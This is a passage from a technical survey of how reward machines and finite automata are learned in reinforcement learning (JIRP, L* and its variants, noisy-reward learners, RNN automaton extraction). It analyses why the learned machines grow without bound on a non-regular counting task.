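steps. On the way, they prove that the hypothesis eventually gives the correct rewards on all attainable label sequences.

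The first half of the proof shows that the hypothesis eventually stops changing. The true machine is consistent with every sample, so a smallest consistent machine never has more than |A| states. The hypotheses never shrink, because a smaller machine that fits the larger sample would already have fitted the earlier one. The search never returns to a hypothesis that a counterexample has ruled out, because the counterexample stays in the sample. There are only finitely many machines with at most |A| states, so the search must settle on one.

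That machine could still be wrong on a sequence longer than any episode. The second half of the proof rules this out by showing that two machines that disagree on some attainable sequence also disagree on a fairly short one. The exponential term comes from the environment. Different paths through a grid can produce the same labels, so a deterministic automaton for the attainable sequences has to track the set of cells the agent might be in. An environment with |M| states has up to 2^|M| such sets.

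For the office world, which has 108 cells and a true machine with four states, the formula requires about 3.2 × 10^33 steps per episode. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 and their experiments still succeeded, which suggests that the algorithm can work with much shorter episodes than the premise requires.

Corazza and colleagues give a shorter argument with a far smaller bound. Suppose a hypothesis H and the true machine disagree on some attainable sequence. In a shortest such sequence, they disagree at the last label. Before each label, the environment, the true machine and H are each in some state, which gives a triple of states. If the same triple occurred twice, the labels between the two occurrences could be cut out. The environment could still produce the shortened sequence, because it would be back in the same state. Both machines would read the last label in the same states as before,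 so they would still disagree. This contradicts the sequence being shortest, so no triple occurs twice, and the sequence has at most |M| × |A| × |H| labels.

They credit a polynomial bound of the same form to Neider and colleagues (2021). Since H never has more states than the true machine, the office example needs at most 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps, not far from the 1,000 used in the experiments. But the bound can be loose. When N is limited to 1,000, the counting task's machine has 2,002 states, so the bound in a 108-cell grid is about 433 million steps, although the longest rewarded sequence has only 2,001 labels.

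When the counting task has no limit on N and the agent can observe A any number of times, there is no finite |A| to put into either formula. No episode length satisfies the premise, so neither result applies. The proof used the size of the true machine to limit how large the hypotheses could grow, and this task has no such limit.

Even for a regular task, the user rarely knows |A| before learning the machine. Corazza and colleagues note that the number of states in their own bound is unknown in practice, so the user has to choose the episode limit. The episodes may therefore be too short even when the hypothesis has stopped changing.

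### What happens when episodes have a cap

In practice, every run limits episodes to some maximum length m. Xu and colleagues don't treat non-regular tasks, but the argument below adapts their proof to derive what JIRP eventually learns on them. They don't state this result themselves.

Let B be a smallest reward machine that is correct on every attainable sequence of at most m labels. Such a machine always exists because the tree of these sequences is finite.

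- Every trace in the sample is attainable and has at most m labels, so B is consistent with the sample at all times. JIRP returns a smallest consistent machine, so no hypothesis has more states than B.
- Each counterexample is new to the sample, and only finitely many label sequences have at most m labels. The hypothesis therefore changes only finitely often.
- Because the agent never stops exploring, it almost surely produces every attainable sequence of at most m labels again and again. If the final hypothesis were wrong on one of them, the agent would produce that sequence later and the hypothesis would change once more. So the final hypothesis is right on all of them.
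- By the choice of B, any machine that is right on all of them has at least as many states as B.

JIRP thus converges to a machine with exactly as many states as B. If the agent can produce the letters in any order, this number is the reward-machine version of the automaticity at horizon m. If the environment produces only a's, then one b, then c's, about half as many states are enough, as in the previous section.

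| Cap on labels per episode | Largest N that fits | States if any order is attainable | States if only a's, one b, then c's are attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 101 | 50 | 102 | 51 |
| 201 | 100 | 202 | 101 |

The task is the same in every row. Raising the cap from 101 to 201 labels adds 100 states in the third column, and the growth would continue however many rows were added. The derivation also doesn't determine which of the equally small machines JIRP returns. The choice between the cut-off machine and the looping one, for instance, depends on the order in which the solver tries its options.

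In a grid, steps onto blank cells use up part of the episode, so a cap on steps corresponds to a lower cap on letters. The settled machine may also take very long to appear. The proof only guarantees that the agent takes each action with probability at least ε divided by the number of actions, where ε is the random exploration rate. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of a particular sequence of seven moves is only about 6 × 10^−12 per episode. The actual probability is higher when the agent's current policy already leads in the right direction, but a run of ordinary length will still often stop at a machine that reflects the largest N the agent happened to complete, well below the number in the table.

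The solver's work also grows with the machine. With three labels and 102 states, the transitions alone require 31,212 variables. Before accepting 102 states, the solver must also prove that no 101-state machine fits the traces, and such proofs can be the slowest part of the search.

### Learners with a state limit

Many learners limit the number of states. When the limit is too small for the task, some report failure and others return a machine that is wrong on part of the sample.

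The software Corazza and colleagues use for their experiments tries machines with at most 10 states and stops training with an error if none fits. A reward-machine learner with the same limit could fit the counting task for N up to 4. If letters can come in any order, it would fail once its sample determined the rewards up to length 11, because fitting those rewards requires 12 states. The user can tell from the error that something is missing, but not whether the task needs 12 states or infinitely many.

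Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learn subgoal automata, whose transitions stand for events that the agent can treat as intermediate goals. They use inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of logical rules that explains given examples. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) build on this encoding and describe it in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Facts list the automaton's transitions, and rules state which events must be present or absent for the agent to follow each one. The examples are complete and partial episodes. Episodes that reach the goal must end in the accepting state, those that fail permanently must end in the rejecting state, and unfinished ones must end in neither.

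The program can use only states from a fixed set. In the noise-free version, the rules must cover every example, so the problem has no solution if the set is too small, which is similar to the error above. A user can enlarge the set and try again, but for the counting task, some longer trace will always make the new set too small.

Preprocessing may remove the count from the examples before such learners begin their search. Parac and colleagues delete empty labels from each trace and then collapse runs of identical labels into one, a step for which they cite both Furelos-Blanco's group and Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues. This shortens the traces considerably and does no harm in a task like fetching coffee. In the counting task, however, it turns both the completed sequence aabcc and the unfinished aabc into abc. No automaton of any size can then accept one and reject the other, so learning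 a counting task with these tools requires turning the compression off.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues instead fix a maximum number of states and look for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. For each machine state and current label, their learner collects the set of labels that came next in the traces, and it scores a machine higher when these sets are small. It uses tabu search, a form of local search that repeatedly moves to the best slightly changed version of the current machine while avoiding machines it has recently visited.

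If the limit is too small, this search still returns the best-scoring machine it found, but some of that machine's states combine histories that should be separate. On the counting task, the objective may not favour counting. The agent doesn't know when A will change to B, so the next letter is as hard to predict after three a's as after two. The count improves the predictions only if they include the reward or the end of the episode.

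In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay infer a machine from an expert's behaviour without using the rewards. They assume the learner knows how the expert acts in each environment state after each label sequence, up to a certain depth. A SAT solver then finds a machine that accounts for the differences in behaviour. The depth needed to guarantee a correct machine, up to differences that don't show in behaviour, depends on the number of environment states and an upper bound on the number of machine states. A non-regular task has no such bound. If the user supplies one, the learner can return a machine that matches the expert's behaviour only to the observed depth, or find none once the data go deep enough to require more states.

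### Growth caused by noise

A learned machine can also grow because its data are noisy, even when the task is simple. One state is enough for a task that rewards every b, but suppose each reward varies randomly between 0.9 and 1.1. If the agent receives 1.03 for b, 0.97 for the b in ab and 1.01 for the b in aab, an exact learner needs three states, because one state can give only one reward for b. Each new trace may require another state. If the agent later receives 0.95 for the trace b, which earlier gave 1.03, no machine of any size fits the sample, and a search through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never end.

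Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) describe both problems in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. They tested JIRP on two tasks with noisy rewards, mining ore and growing crops, and it timed out on both. They attribute the timeout in the mining task to JIRP trying to infer larger and larger machines.

Their remedy is a stochastic reward machine, which outputs a probability distribution over rewards at each step instead of a single number. The learner must know a bound ε_c on how far a reward can be from its mean. It counts a trace as consistent if every reward in it lies within ε_c of the machine's expected reward. When a counterexample arrives, the learner first tries to repair the hypothesis by changing its expected rewards but not its states or transitions. If this fails, it searches for a new machine, again starting from one state, with a solver that can also handle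 real numbers. It then re-estimates the expected rewards from all recorded traces.

A simpler method replays each counterexample many times and averages the rewards before running JIRP. In the crop-growing task, this method got stuck because the agent could rarely repeat the same trajectory, even though the method needed only five samples of each. The stochastic learner found an optimal policy in both tasks, and in versions without noise it did as well as JIRP.

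Corazza and colleagues prove that their learner converges to a machine with the correct expected rewards if the noise can't hide the difference between two rewards with different means. The theorem doesn't cover, for example, a task with one reward uniform between 0.1 and 0.2 and another uniform between 0 and 1. It also assumes that a finite machine generates the rewards, so it doesn't cover non-regular tasks.

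The tolerance stops the growth caused by noisy rewards, but not the growth caused by counting. With ε_c = 0.1, the task that rewards every b needs only one state again. In the counting task, a success earns between 0.9 and 1.1 and everything else earns 0. No single expected reward is within 0.1 of both a success's reward and 0, so a^i and a^j still need different states, and the machine grows as it would without noise. If a machine keeps growing after the user has set a correct tolerance, noise in the rewards alone cannot explain the growth.

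Label noise requires a different remedy. If a sensor misses the first a in aaabccc, the agent records aabccc with the reward on the third c. A genuine aabcc has its reward on the second c, where the noisy trace has none, so again no machine fits both.

Such errors are common even with good sensors. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and reports none 99% of the time when it isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is there is only about 65%. Their learner, Prob-IRM, takes these probabilities into account by drawing several possible label sequences from each noisy trace. Each distinct sequence becomes an example with a finite penalty, which increases with the number of times the sequence was drawn. The learner then minimises the total length of its rules plus the penalties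 for the examples it leaves unexplained.

The learner also looks for a new machine only when the average mismatch over several episodes exceeds a threshold, because a single trace that seems to contradict the current machine may just be a sensor error. It replaces the old machine only if the new one scores better.

This keeps the machine from growing with every sensor error, but it can also discard correct evidence. Parac and colleagues point out that a rare trace may receive a low penalty even if it is valid, so they generate extra examples from the current machine to help the learner retain what it has already learned. These examples can't contain a count that the machine has never represented.

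In the counting task, the first trace with a new N is always rare, even with the compression turned off. If the rules for two more states add 10 to the score and leaving the trace unexplained adds 3, the learner keeps the smaller machine. The state count then levels off as it would for a regular task, although the machine is still wrong about every larger N.

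## L*-style learning: a new state for every new count

The passive learners of the previous section use whatever traces the agent produces, whereas the L* algorithm chooses which strings to query. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner can identify any regular language exactly if a teacher answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether the learner's hypothesis is right on every string, and if it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample.

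### The observation table

L* keeps the answers in an observation table, whose rows stand for prefixes and whose columns stand for suffixes. The entry for prefix s and suffix e is 1 if the string se earns the reward and 0 if it doesn't. The learner maintains a set S of prefixes and a set E of suffixes, each starting with only the empty string ε. The table has a row for every prefix s in S and for every extension sσ, where σ is a single label.

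If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix separates them, so by the Myhill–Nerode argument they need different states. If their rows are equal, nothing has separated them yet, and L* lets them share a state. Before it builds a machine, the table must have two properties:

- It is closed if the row of every extension also occurs as the row of some member of S. If the row of sσ does not, the machine would have no state to enter on σ after s, so L* adds sσ to S.
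- It is consistent if any two members of S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same further label. If s₁ and s₂ have equal rows but s₁σ and s₂σ differ in column e, L* adds the suffix σe to E, which separates s₁ from s₂.

The hypothesis then has one state for each distinct row in S. Its initial state is the row of ε, and label σ leads from the row of s to the row of sσ. A state accepts if its entry in column ε is 1. L* presents this DFA in an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new entries with membership queries, repairs the table and builds the next hypothesis.

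### The guarantee for regular tasks

Suppose the smallest DFA for the task has n states. The table cannot have more than n distinct rows, because prefixes with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, as explained below. L* therefore receives at most n − 1 counterexamples and makes at most n equivalence queries, including the one the teacher confirms.

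The table also stays fairly small. Every repair for consistency splits a group of equal rows, so E never has more than n suffixes. Repairs for closedness add at most n − 1 prefixes to S, and each counterexample adds at most as many prefixes as it has labels. With k labels and counterexamples of at most ℓ labels, S has at most n + ℓ(n − 1) members, and the number of entries is at most

n × (k(n + ℓ(n − 1)) + 1).

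This is polynomial in n and ℓ. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) add that the dependence on ℓ disappears if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. By Moore's result, such a counterexample can't be much longer than twice n.

A common variant keeps only one prefix per state, so no two members of S have equal rows and the learner doesn't need the consistency check. The learner also uses binary search to process a counterexample, instead of adding every prefix of it. It replaces a prefix of the counterexample with the stored prefix for the state the hypothesis reaches, and searches over the length of the replaced prefix to find where the correct answer changes. That position gives one new prefix and one new suffix, and the search takes a number of queries logarithmic in the counterexample's length.

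### L* on the counting task

The teacher in this example is perfect and always returns a shortest counterexample, choosing the alphabetically first if there are several. At the start, the only column is ε, and the table isn't closed because b earns the reward and the empty string doesn't. L* therefore adds b to S. The extensions a, c, ba, bb and bc all have the entry 0, like ε, so the table is now closed and consistent. The first hypothesis has two states. It gives the reward for reading b in the start state, and every other transition leads to the start state.

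This machine wrongly accepts ab, so the teacher returns ab. L* adds a and ab to S. The prefixes ε, a and ab all have the entry 0, but adding a b earns the reward after ε and not after a, so the suffix b joins E. The prefixes a and ab still have equal rows. Adding a c earns the reward after ab and not after a, so c joins E as well. The table is then complete:

| Prefix | ε | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
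| ε (in S) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a (in S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (in S) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ab (in S) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| abc (extension) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, aa, ac, ba, bb, bc, aba, abb (extensions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second hypothesis has four states. L* queried abc and found that it earns the reward, before the agent had to complete the task with N = 1. But the string a has the same row as the failed strings, so the machine uses one state for both "one a seen" and "failed", and accepts cbc.

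The teacher returns cbc. L* adds c, cb and cbc to S, and the suffix bc separates a from all three of them. The third hypothesis has five states and accepts exactly b and abc, which makes it the cut-off machine for m = 1. Its shortest counterexample is aabcc. This adds the suffixes cc and bcc and gives seven distinct rows:

| Prefix | ε | b | c | bc | cc | bcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
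| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row except the last has a single 1, in the column for the continuation that completes the task from that prefix. The prefix aaa has only zeros in these columns, so the fourth hypothesis sends a third a to the failed state. The pattern repeats from here.

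| Hypothesis | States | Counterexample | Prefixes that become new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ab | a, ab |
| 2 | 4 | cbc | c |
| 3 | 5 | aabcc | aa, aab |
| 4 | 7 | aaabccc | aaa, aaab |
| 5 | 9 | aaaabcccc | aaaa, aaaab |

From the third hypothesis on, the machine for each m has 2m + 3 states, which equals the automaticity at horizon 2m + 1. L* thus never builds a larger machine than necessary, but each further count still adds two states. The hundredth hypothesis has 199 states and is wrong about a^99 b c^99.

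L* learns these machines with few queries. When the hypothesis has 13 states, the table has 88 rows and 12 columns, or 1,056 entries, compared with the 265,720 strings within horizon 11. If the task were capped at five a's, L* would go through the same hypotheses and the teacher would confirm the seventh one.

The teacher's choice of counterexamples affects how fast the hypothesis grows. If the teacher answers the five-state hypothesis with a^50 b c^50, the next hypothesis has 103 states. The fifty c's give 50 prefixes with different rows, and the learner's own queries then separate the histories before the b in the same way. A passive learner that stored this one trace would also need at least 50 states, because its machine has to give no reward for the first 49 c's and then reward the fiftieth. The binary-search variant grows more gradually. On aabcc, it first adds only the state for aa,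 which gives a six-state machine that still rejects aabcc. The same string is then a counterexample again, and the learner adds the state for aab.

### Why the procedure never stops

The run above used one particular teacher, but L* can't finish on any non-regular task, whichever counterexamples the teacher returns. The proof has three parts.

L* always builds another hypothesis, even though the task has infinitely many classes, because it can make only finitely many repairs between one counterexample and the next. A fixed set of suffixes allows only finitely many different rows, and each closedness repair adds a prefix to S whose row is new, so these repairs can't continue forever without a consistency repair. Each consistency repair lowers the number of pairs of prefixes in S with equal rows by at least one, and closedness repairs never raise that number, so the consistency repairs must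 end too.

When the target language is non-regular, the teacher always has a counterexample. Every hypothesis has finitely many states, so it accepts a regular language, which must differ from the target on some string.

Each counterexample w forces at least one new state. Suppose the number of distinct rows stayed the same after L* processed w. The old columns are still in the table, so prefixes that had different rows before still have different rows. Each new row would therefore match exactly one old row, and the states, transitions and accepting states would be unchanged. The new hypothesis would then be the same as the old one, which is wrong on w. But w is now in S, and a hypothesis is right on every string in S, because reading such a string leads to its own row. This is a contradiction, so the number of states must rise.

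L* therefore produces an endless sequence of hypotheses, each with more states than the last. For a regular task, L* eventually stops because the number of states can't exceed n.

### Producing the string that a query asks about

Reinforcement learning usually has no teacher who knows the task. To find out whether aabcc earns the reward, the agent has to produce that label sequence in the environment, where its actions may have random effects.

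The simplest approach is to keep retrying the query. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman combine L* with standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning. The agent carries out the actions in the query. If the episode departs from the query, the agent explores until the episode ends and tries again in the next one. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the implementation records the answer "no".

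This worked well when the agent only chose which of several slot machines to play, because it could then produce any sequence at will. It worked less well in a 5-by-5 grid where a move went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When the task was to pick fruit after cleaning all the stains, L* slowly built a large DFA that fitted the details of one map. When the task was to pick fruit after two moves to the right, L* found the optimal policy. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) describes the approach as sample inefficient.

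In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues assume that the agent knows the environment's transition probabilities and only has to learn the rewards. This lets them compute the best strategy for producing a queried string of labels. They pair each environment state with the number of labels in the query produced so far, then use the model checker Storm to find the strategy. One version maximises the probability α of success per attempt, so the agent succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. Another minimises the expected number of steps, including resets after a wrong label.

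For a query of 11 labels in a 108-cell grid, this planning problem has only 1,296 pairs. But even the best strategy will rarely succeed if the environment rarely allows the queried string. In LetterEnv, for example, the query has to match the N drawn for that episode. If the environment drew N with probability 2^−(N+1), a query that begins with twenty a's and a b could succeed in only about one episode in two million.

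AFRAI-RL, the algorithm in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), doesn't need the transition probabilities. It turns each membership query into a small learning problem. It builds an automaton that gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label of the query, and the agent learns a separate table of action values for answering queries. If a query is still unanswered after C episodes (500 in the experiments), the algorithm answers "no". It keeps a list of these answers and corrects them if the agent later produces the string.

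The artificial reward is flawed for tasks like counting because the query automaton stays in the same state when the agent produces a label other than the next one in the query. An agent trying to produce aabcc therefore also collects every artificial reward if it produces acabcc, even though the extra c spoils the sequence and leaves the query unanswered.

Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, use the same incentive for tasks with random rewards, such as an office where the coffee machine makes undrinkable coffee 10% of the time. Each table entry records how often the agent has received each reward after a label sequence. Two entries count as different if, for some reward, the observed frequencies differ by more than

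√(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√N + 1/√N′).

Here N and N′ are the numbers of samples for the two entries, and α = 1/M³, where M is the total number of samples. In the counting task, the frequency of the reward is either 0 or 1. If M is 10,000 and the two entries have equally many samples, the test can separate them only once each has 57, so a new count gets its own state only after the agent has produced the relevant strings dozens of times. When a transition has too little data, the learned machine moves to a special failure state, which reveals at least part of what it hasn't learned.

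Some queries are about strings that the environment can't produce. In an earlier version of their work, *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) point out that L* can be given arbitrary answers to these queries, because the agent will never need those rewards when it plans. But the answers can affect the size of the machine. The earlier machine with m + 2 states, which suits an environment that produces only a's, then one b, then c's, accepts the impossible string aacc. If the answer for aacc is "no", L* rules this machine out and builds the one with 2m + 3 states.

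Always answering "no" keeps a regular task regular, because the attainable rewarded sequences form a regular language. If the arbitrary answers instead followed no finite pattern, the limit of n hypotheses would no longer apply, and L* could keep adding states for strings that the agent never sees.

### What stands in for the equivalence query

No agent can try every string, so these learners wait for a counterexample to appear in the agent's experience, as JIRP does. Gaon and Brafman first search the stored traces, then let the agent continue learning with the current hypothesis. AFRAI-RL does the same with its own table of action values for the hypothesis. Velasquez and colleagues also count any label sequence new to the agent as a counterexample, and they end the search after a set number of episodes. A learner could also test the hypothesis on random strings. *Queries and Concept Learning*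 (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with such sampling, which can only show that a hypothesis is probably approximately correct.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues ask a domain expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to achieve, and use it to decide how to search for counterexamples. If the best strategy under the hypothesis has a lower expected average, the hypothesis must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it follows the best strategy until the rewards contradict the hypothesis. The researchers prove that, with probability 1, the agent either earns the expected average in the long run or finds a counterexample.

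This guarantee concerns the agent's reward, not the correctness of the machine. Suppose the agent can decide how often to visit A. It succeeds fastest with N = 0, by going straight to B and then resetting. Under the five-state hypothesis above, the agent can do this forever and always receive the reward it expects, so the machine stops growing even though it is wrong about every N above 1.

The earlier version by Rens and Raskin uses conformance testing when the hypothesis predicts too little reward. The agent runs a prepared set of test strings and compares the outputs. Rens and Raskin note that in a random environment the agent can finish these tests only with probability 1, not with certainty. They also note that a finite set of tests can be complete if there is a known bound on the number of states in the true machine. The counting task has no such bound.

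The automaton can also stop growing when the agent gives up on a membership query. If the agent can't produce a^20 b c^20 in the allowed number of attempts, the learner wrongly records that the string earns no reward. The hypothesis fits this entry without the states for a twentieth a, so the learner doesn't add them.

Gaon and Brafman limited the size of their machines more directly. They found that long traces produced DFAs that were too large, so they gradually shortened the traces towards the length of the shortest rewarded one. If a DFA had more than 20 states, they treated it as a failure, halved the maximum length of the unrewarded traces and ran the inference again. This removes irrelevant detail in a short regular task, but in the counting task the shortest rewarded sequence is a single b, so shortening the traces removes the evidence that the agent has to count.

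### Where the assumption of regularity enters

Gaon and Brafman prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if the rewards are regular functions of the history and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof relies on L* making finitely many queries, which is guaranteed only for regular tasks. It also assumes that the agent repeats each query until it succeeds, which their implementation doesn't do.

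Rens, Raskin and colleagues assume that the rewards come from a finite Mealy machine, an automaton that outputs a reward at each step. They prove that the learner eventually finds a hypothesis whose predicted value is at least the expert's, if that value is achievable. The proof bounds the number of times the search can restart by the number of states in the true machine. Velasquez and colleagues also define their learning target as a machine with finitely many states.

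AFRAI-RL seems to need a weaker assumption. Xu, Wu and colleagues claim that in episodic reinforcement learning, a finite reward automaton can express any reward function with finitely many reward values. They restrict the learning algorithm to such functions and conclude that a finite automaton exists.

The counting task has only two reward values, 0 and 1, and no finite automaton is correct on all its sequences. The claim is nevertheless true as stated, because "episodic" means that no episode exceeds a fixed length. The proof creates a state for each time step of each possible trajectory up to that length. To keep the machine deterministic, trajectories that begin with the same labels must share states, so the construction becomes the tree of all label sequences up to that length, which is finite for any task.

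| Maximum episode length | States in the tree | Fewest reward machine states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 88,573 | 12 |
| 25 | about 424 billion | 26 |

This argument does not depend on assuming finitely many rewards since, as Xu, Wu and colleagues remark, a finite horizon allows only finitely many reward values anyway. The theorem establishes that, for each episode length, some finite machine is correct up to that length. This fact also makes automaticity well defined, and it is compatible with the machine growing without limit as episodes get longer.

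The convergence theorem for AFRAI-RL then requires the same episode length as JIRP's, at least 2^(|M|+1) (|A| + 1) − 1 steps. For the counting task, the size of the true machine, |A|, depends on the episode length. If episodes have at most e = 2m + 1 labels and the letters can come in any order, the smallest machine has e + 1 states. The condition becomes e ≥ 2^(|M|+1) (e + 2) − 1, which no value of e satisfies because 2^(|M|+1) is at least 4. Longer episodes require a larger machine, which requires still longer episodes.

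The experiments don't test this case, because their office and Minecraft tasks are fixed sequences of at most six visits and are therefore all regular. AFRAI-RL found an optimal policy in all five tasks, while the SAT-based version of JIRP did so in only one. In that task, AFRAI-RL needed about 4.0 million training steps and JIRP about 4.5 million. The paper's introduction gives AFRAI-RL's smallest advantage as "88.8% faster" convergence, but these figures amount to about 11% fewer steps.

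### Learning a machine for a stated length

The episode limit creates another problem for L*. In the run on the counting task, by the time the hypothesis has 13 states, S contains a^5 b c^5 (11 labels) and E contains b c^5 (six labels). Joining them with one label in between gives an 18-label query, which an agent whose episodes end after 11 labels can never produce. Answering "no" to every such query changes the task, because the learner then has to reject all strings longer than the limit.

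Rejecting traces that are too long for an episode adds no states in the counting task, because the cut-off machine already rejects them. In other tasks it can add many. In the earlier example of strings with equally many 0s and 1s, it raises the number of states at horizon 100 from 101 to 2,602. AFRAI-RL is especially prone to this because its membership queries include the rewards and test whether a whole trace is correct, so a correct trace that is too long for an episode gets the answer "no". As written, the algorithm can then need different states for two histories just because one leaves less time in the episode.

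Ipate's adaptation of L* (2012) avoids this by learning a cover automaton for a maximum string length that the user sets in advance. The learner compares two prefixes only on suffixes that keep both strings within the limit, so it replaces equality of rows with the similarity relation described earlier. The equivalence query tests only whether the hypothesis is correct up to the limit, so a teacher could in principle answer it by checking the finitely many strings within that limit.

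Similarity isn't transitive, so a prefix can be similar to more than one state, and the learner needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose it always chooses the state with the shortest stored prefix. At horizon 11, a^6 is similar to both a^5 and c, and c is shorter, so a sixth a leads to the failed state. The other free transitions lead there for the same reason. This rule therefore selects the cut-off machine from the 256 smallest machines.

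| Stated length | DFA states | Reward machine states | Rewarded sequences it accepts | Shortest rewarded sequence it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13 | 12 | N from 0 to 5 | a^6 b c^6, length 13 |
| 25 | 27 | 26 | N from 0 to 12 | a^13 b c^13, length 27 |

This procedure stops on the counting task because a finite machine can satisfy the request, whereas L* with a perfect teacher never stops. A different rule for choosing between states could return the looping machine, which is already wrong at length 12.

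The stated length is therefore part of the result and must be kept with the machine. An agent that uses the 13-state machine can count its labels and stop relying on the predicted rewards after the eleventh, but it needs a counter outside the machine to do this. That counter only has to count to 11.

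## What has been measured, and what a growing state count reveals

The state counts so far have come from derivations, and experiments on recurrent neural networks show the same growth. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. At the end of the string, it accepts or rejects based on the hidden state. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers can use it as the teacher for L* and inspect the DFA that L* builds.

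### Brackets, one level at a time

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) did this for balanced round brackets in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The strings could also contain any of the 26 letters, which don't affect the balance. They trained two common types of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,700 strings each, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Both learned to classify every training string correctly.

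The method answers a membership query by running the network on the string. For an equivalence query, it builds a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. It then looks for a string that this automaton and the hypothesis classify differently, and runs the network on it. If the hypothesis is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the method splits one of the rougher automaton's regions and searches again. Every counterexample therefore shows a real difference between the hypothesis and the network, but when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network.

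Each run had a limit of 400 seconds. L* proposed automata that were correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Weiss and colleagues draw four of these automata, first a flawed one for depth 1 and then correct ones for depths 1, 2 and 5. The smallest DFA for brackets nested up to depth d has d + 2 states, one for each possible number of open brackets and one for failure. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so the three correct automata have 3, 4 and 7 states.

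| Counterexample | Depth the next DFA handles | States | Time to find it, GRU (seconds) | Time to find it, LSTM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| )) | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| (()) | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ((())) | 3 | 5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 levels | 4 | 6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 levels | 5 | 7 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 levels | 6 | 8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 levels | 7 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 levels | 8 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

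Bracket strings need about half as many states as the counting task. At horizon n = 2d + 1, the smallest DFA has d + 2 states, which equals Karp's lower bound of (n + 3)/2.

Both runs stopped making progress at depth 8, for different reasons. The LSTM run found a ninth counterexample after another 14 seconds, but time ran out while L* was still updating its table. In the GRU run, the ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts. The next DFA resembled one for balanced brackets but wasn't quite right at any depth, because L* had begun to learn the network's mistake.

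The researchers also tried a weaker teacher that looked for counterexamples among random strings, up to 1,000 of each length. In 400 seconds, L* reached only depth 2 on the GRU and depth 3 on the LSTM, where the last counterexample alone took almost four minutes to find. The state count stopped at four or five, although L* could have learned several more levels from the same networks.

### Error rates with a fixed number of states

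*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) limits the number of states during training instead of letting the automaton grow. The network learns k reference vectors. After each symbol, it replaces its hidden state with a weighted average of these vectors, giving the most weight to those that best match the hidden state. If nearly all the weight goes to one vector and the network has no other memory, it behaves like a DFA with at most k states.

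The researchers trained such networks on five small regular languages from a standard benchmark. Each network had 50 vectors available but used only as many as there are states in the smallest correct DFA. So when the task is regular and training succeeds, the number of states can settle at the right value even if many more are available.

Wang and colleagues use a DFA that recognises balanced brackets only up to depth 4 to illustrate the problem. They then trained LSTMs, which have a second memory, the cell state, whose values have no fixed upper limit. The training strings had brackets nested up to 5 deep, and the test strings had deeper nesting. The table gives the percentage of test strings that each network misclassified. The last two columns are for a version that also uses the cell state to control what is stored and what is forgotten.

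| Depth | Maximum length | Ordinary LSTM | With 5 reference vectors | Also consulting the cell state | The same, with little training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| 10 to 20 | 100 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 200 | 34.1 | 31.3 | 0.3 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |

The ordinary LSTM is almost perfect at the depth it was trained on but worse than random guessing at depth 20. At depths 10 to 20, doubling the maximum length barely changes its error rate, so depth seems to be the main difficulty. The reference vectors alone hardly help. The version that uses the cell state does much better when trained on 22,286 strings (all columns but the last), but not when trained on 1,008 (the last column).

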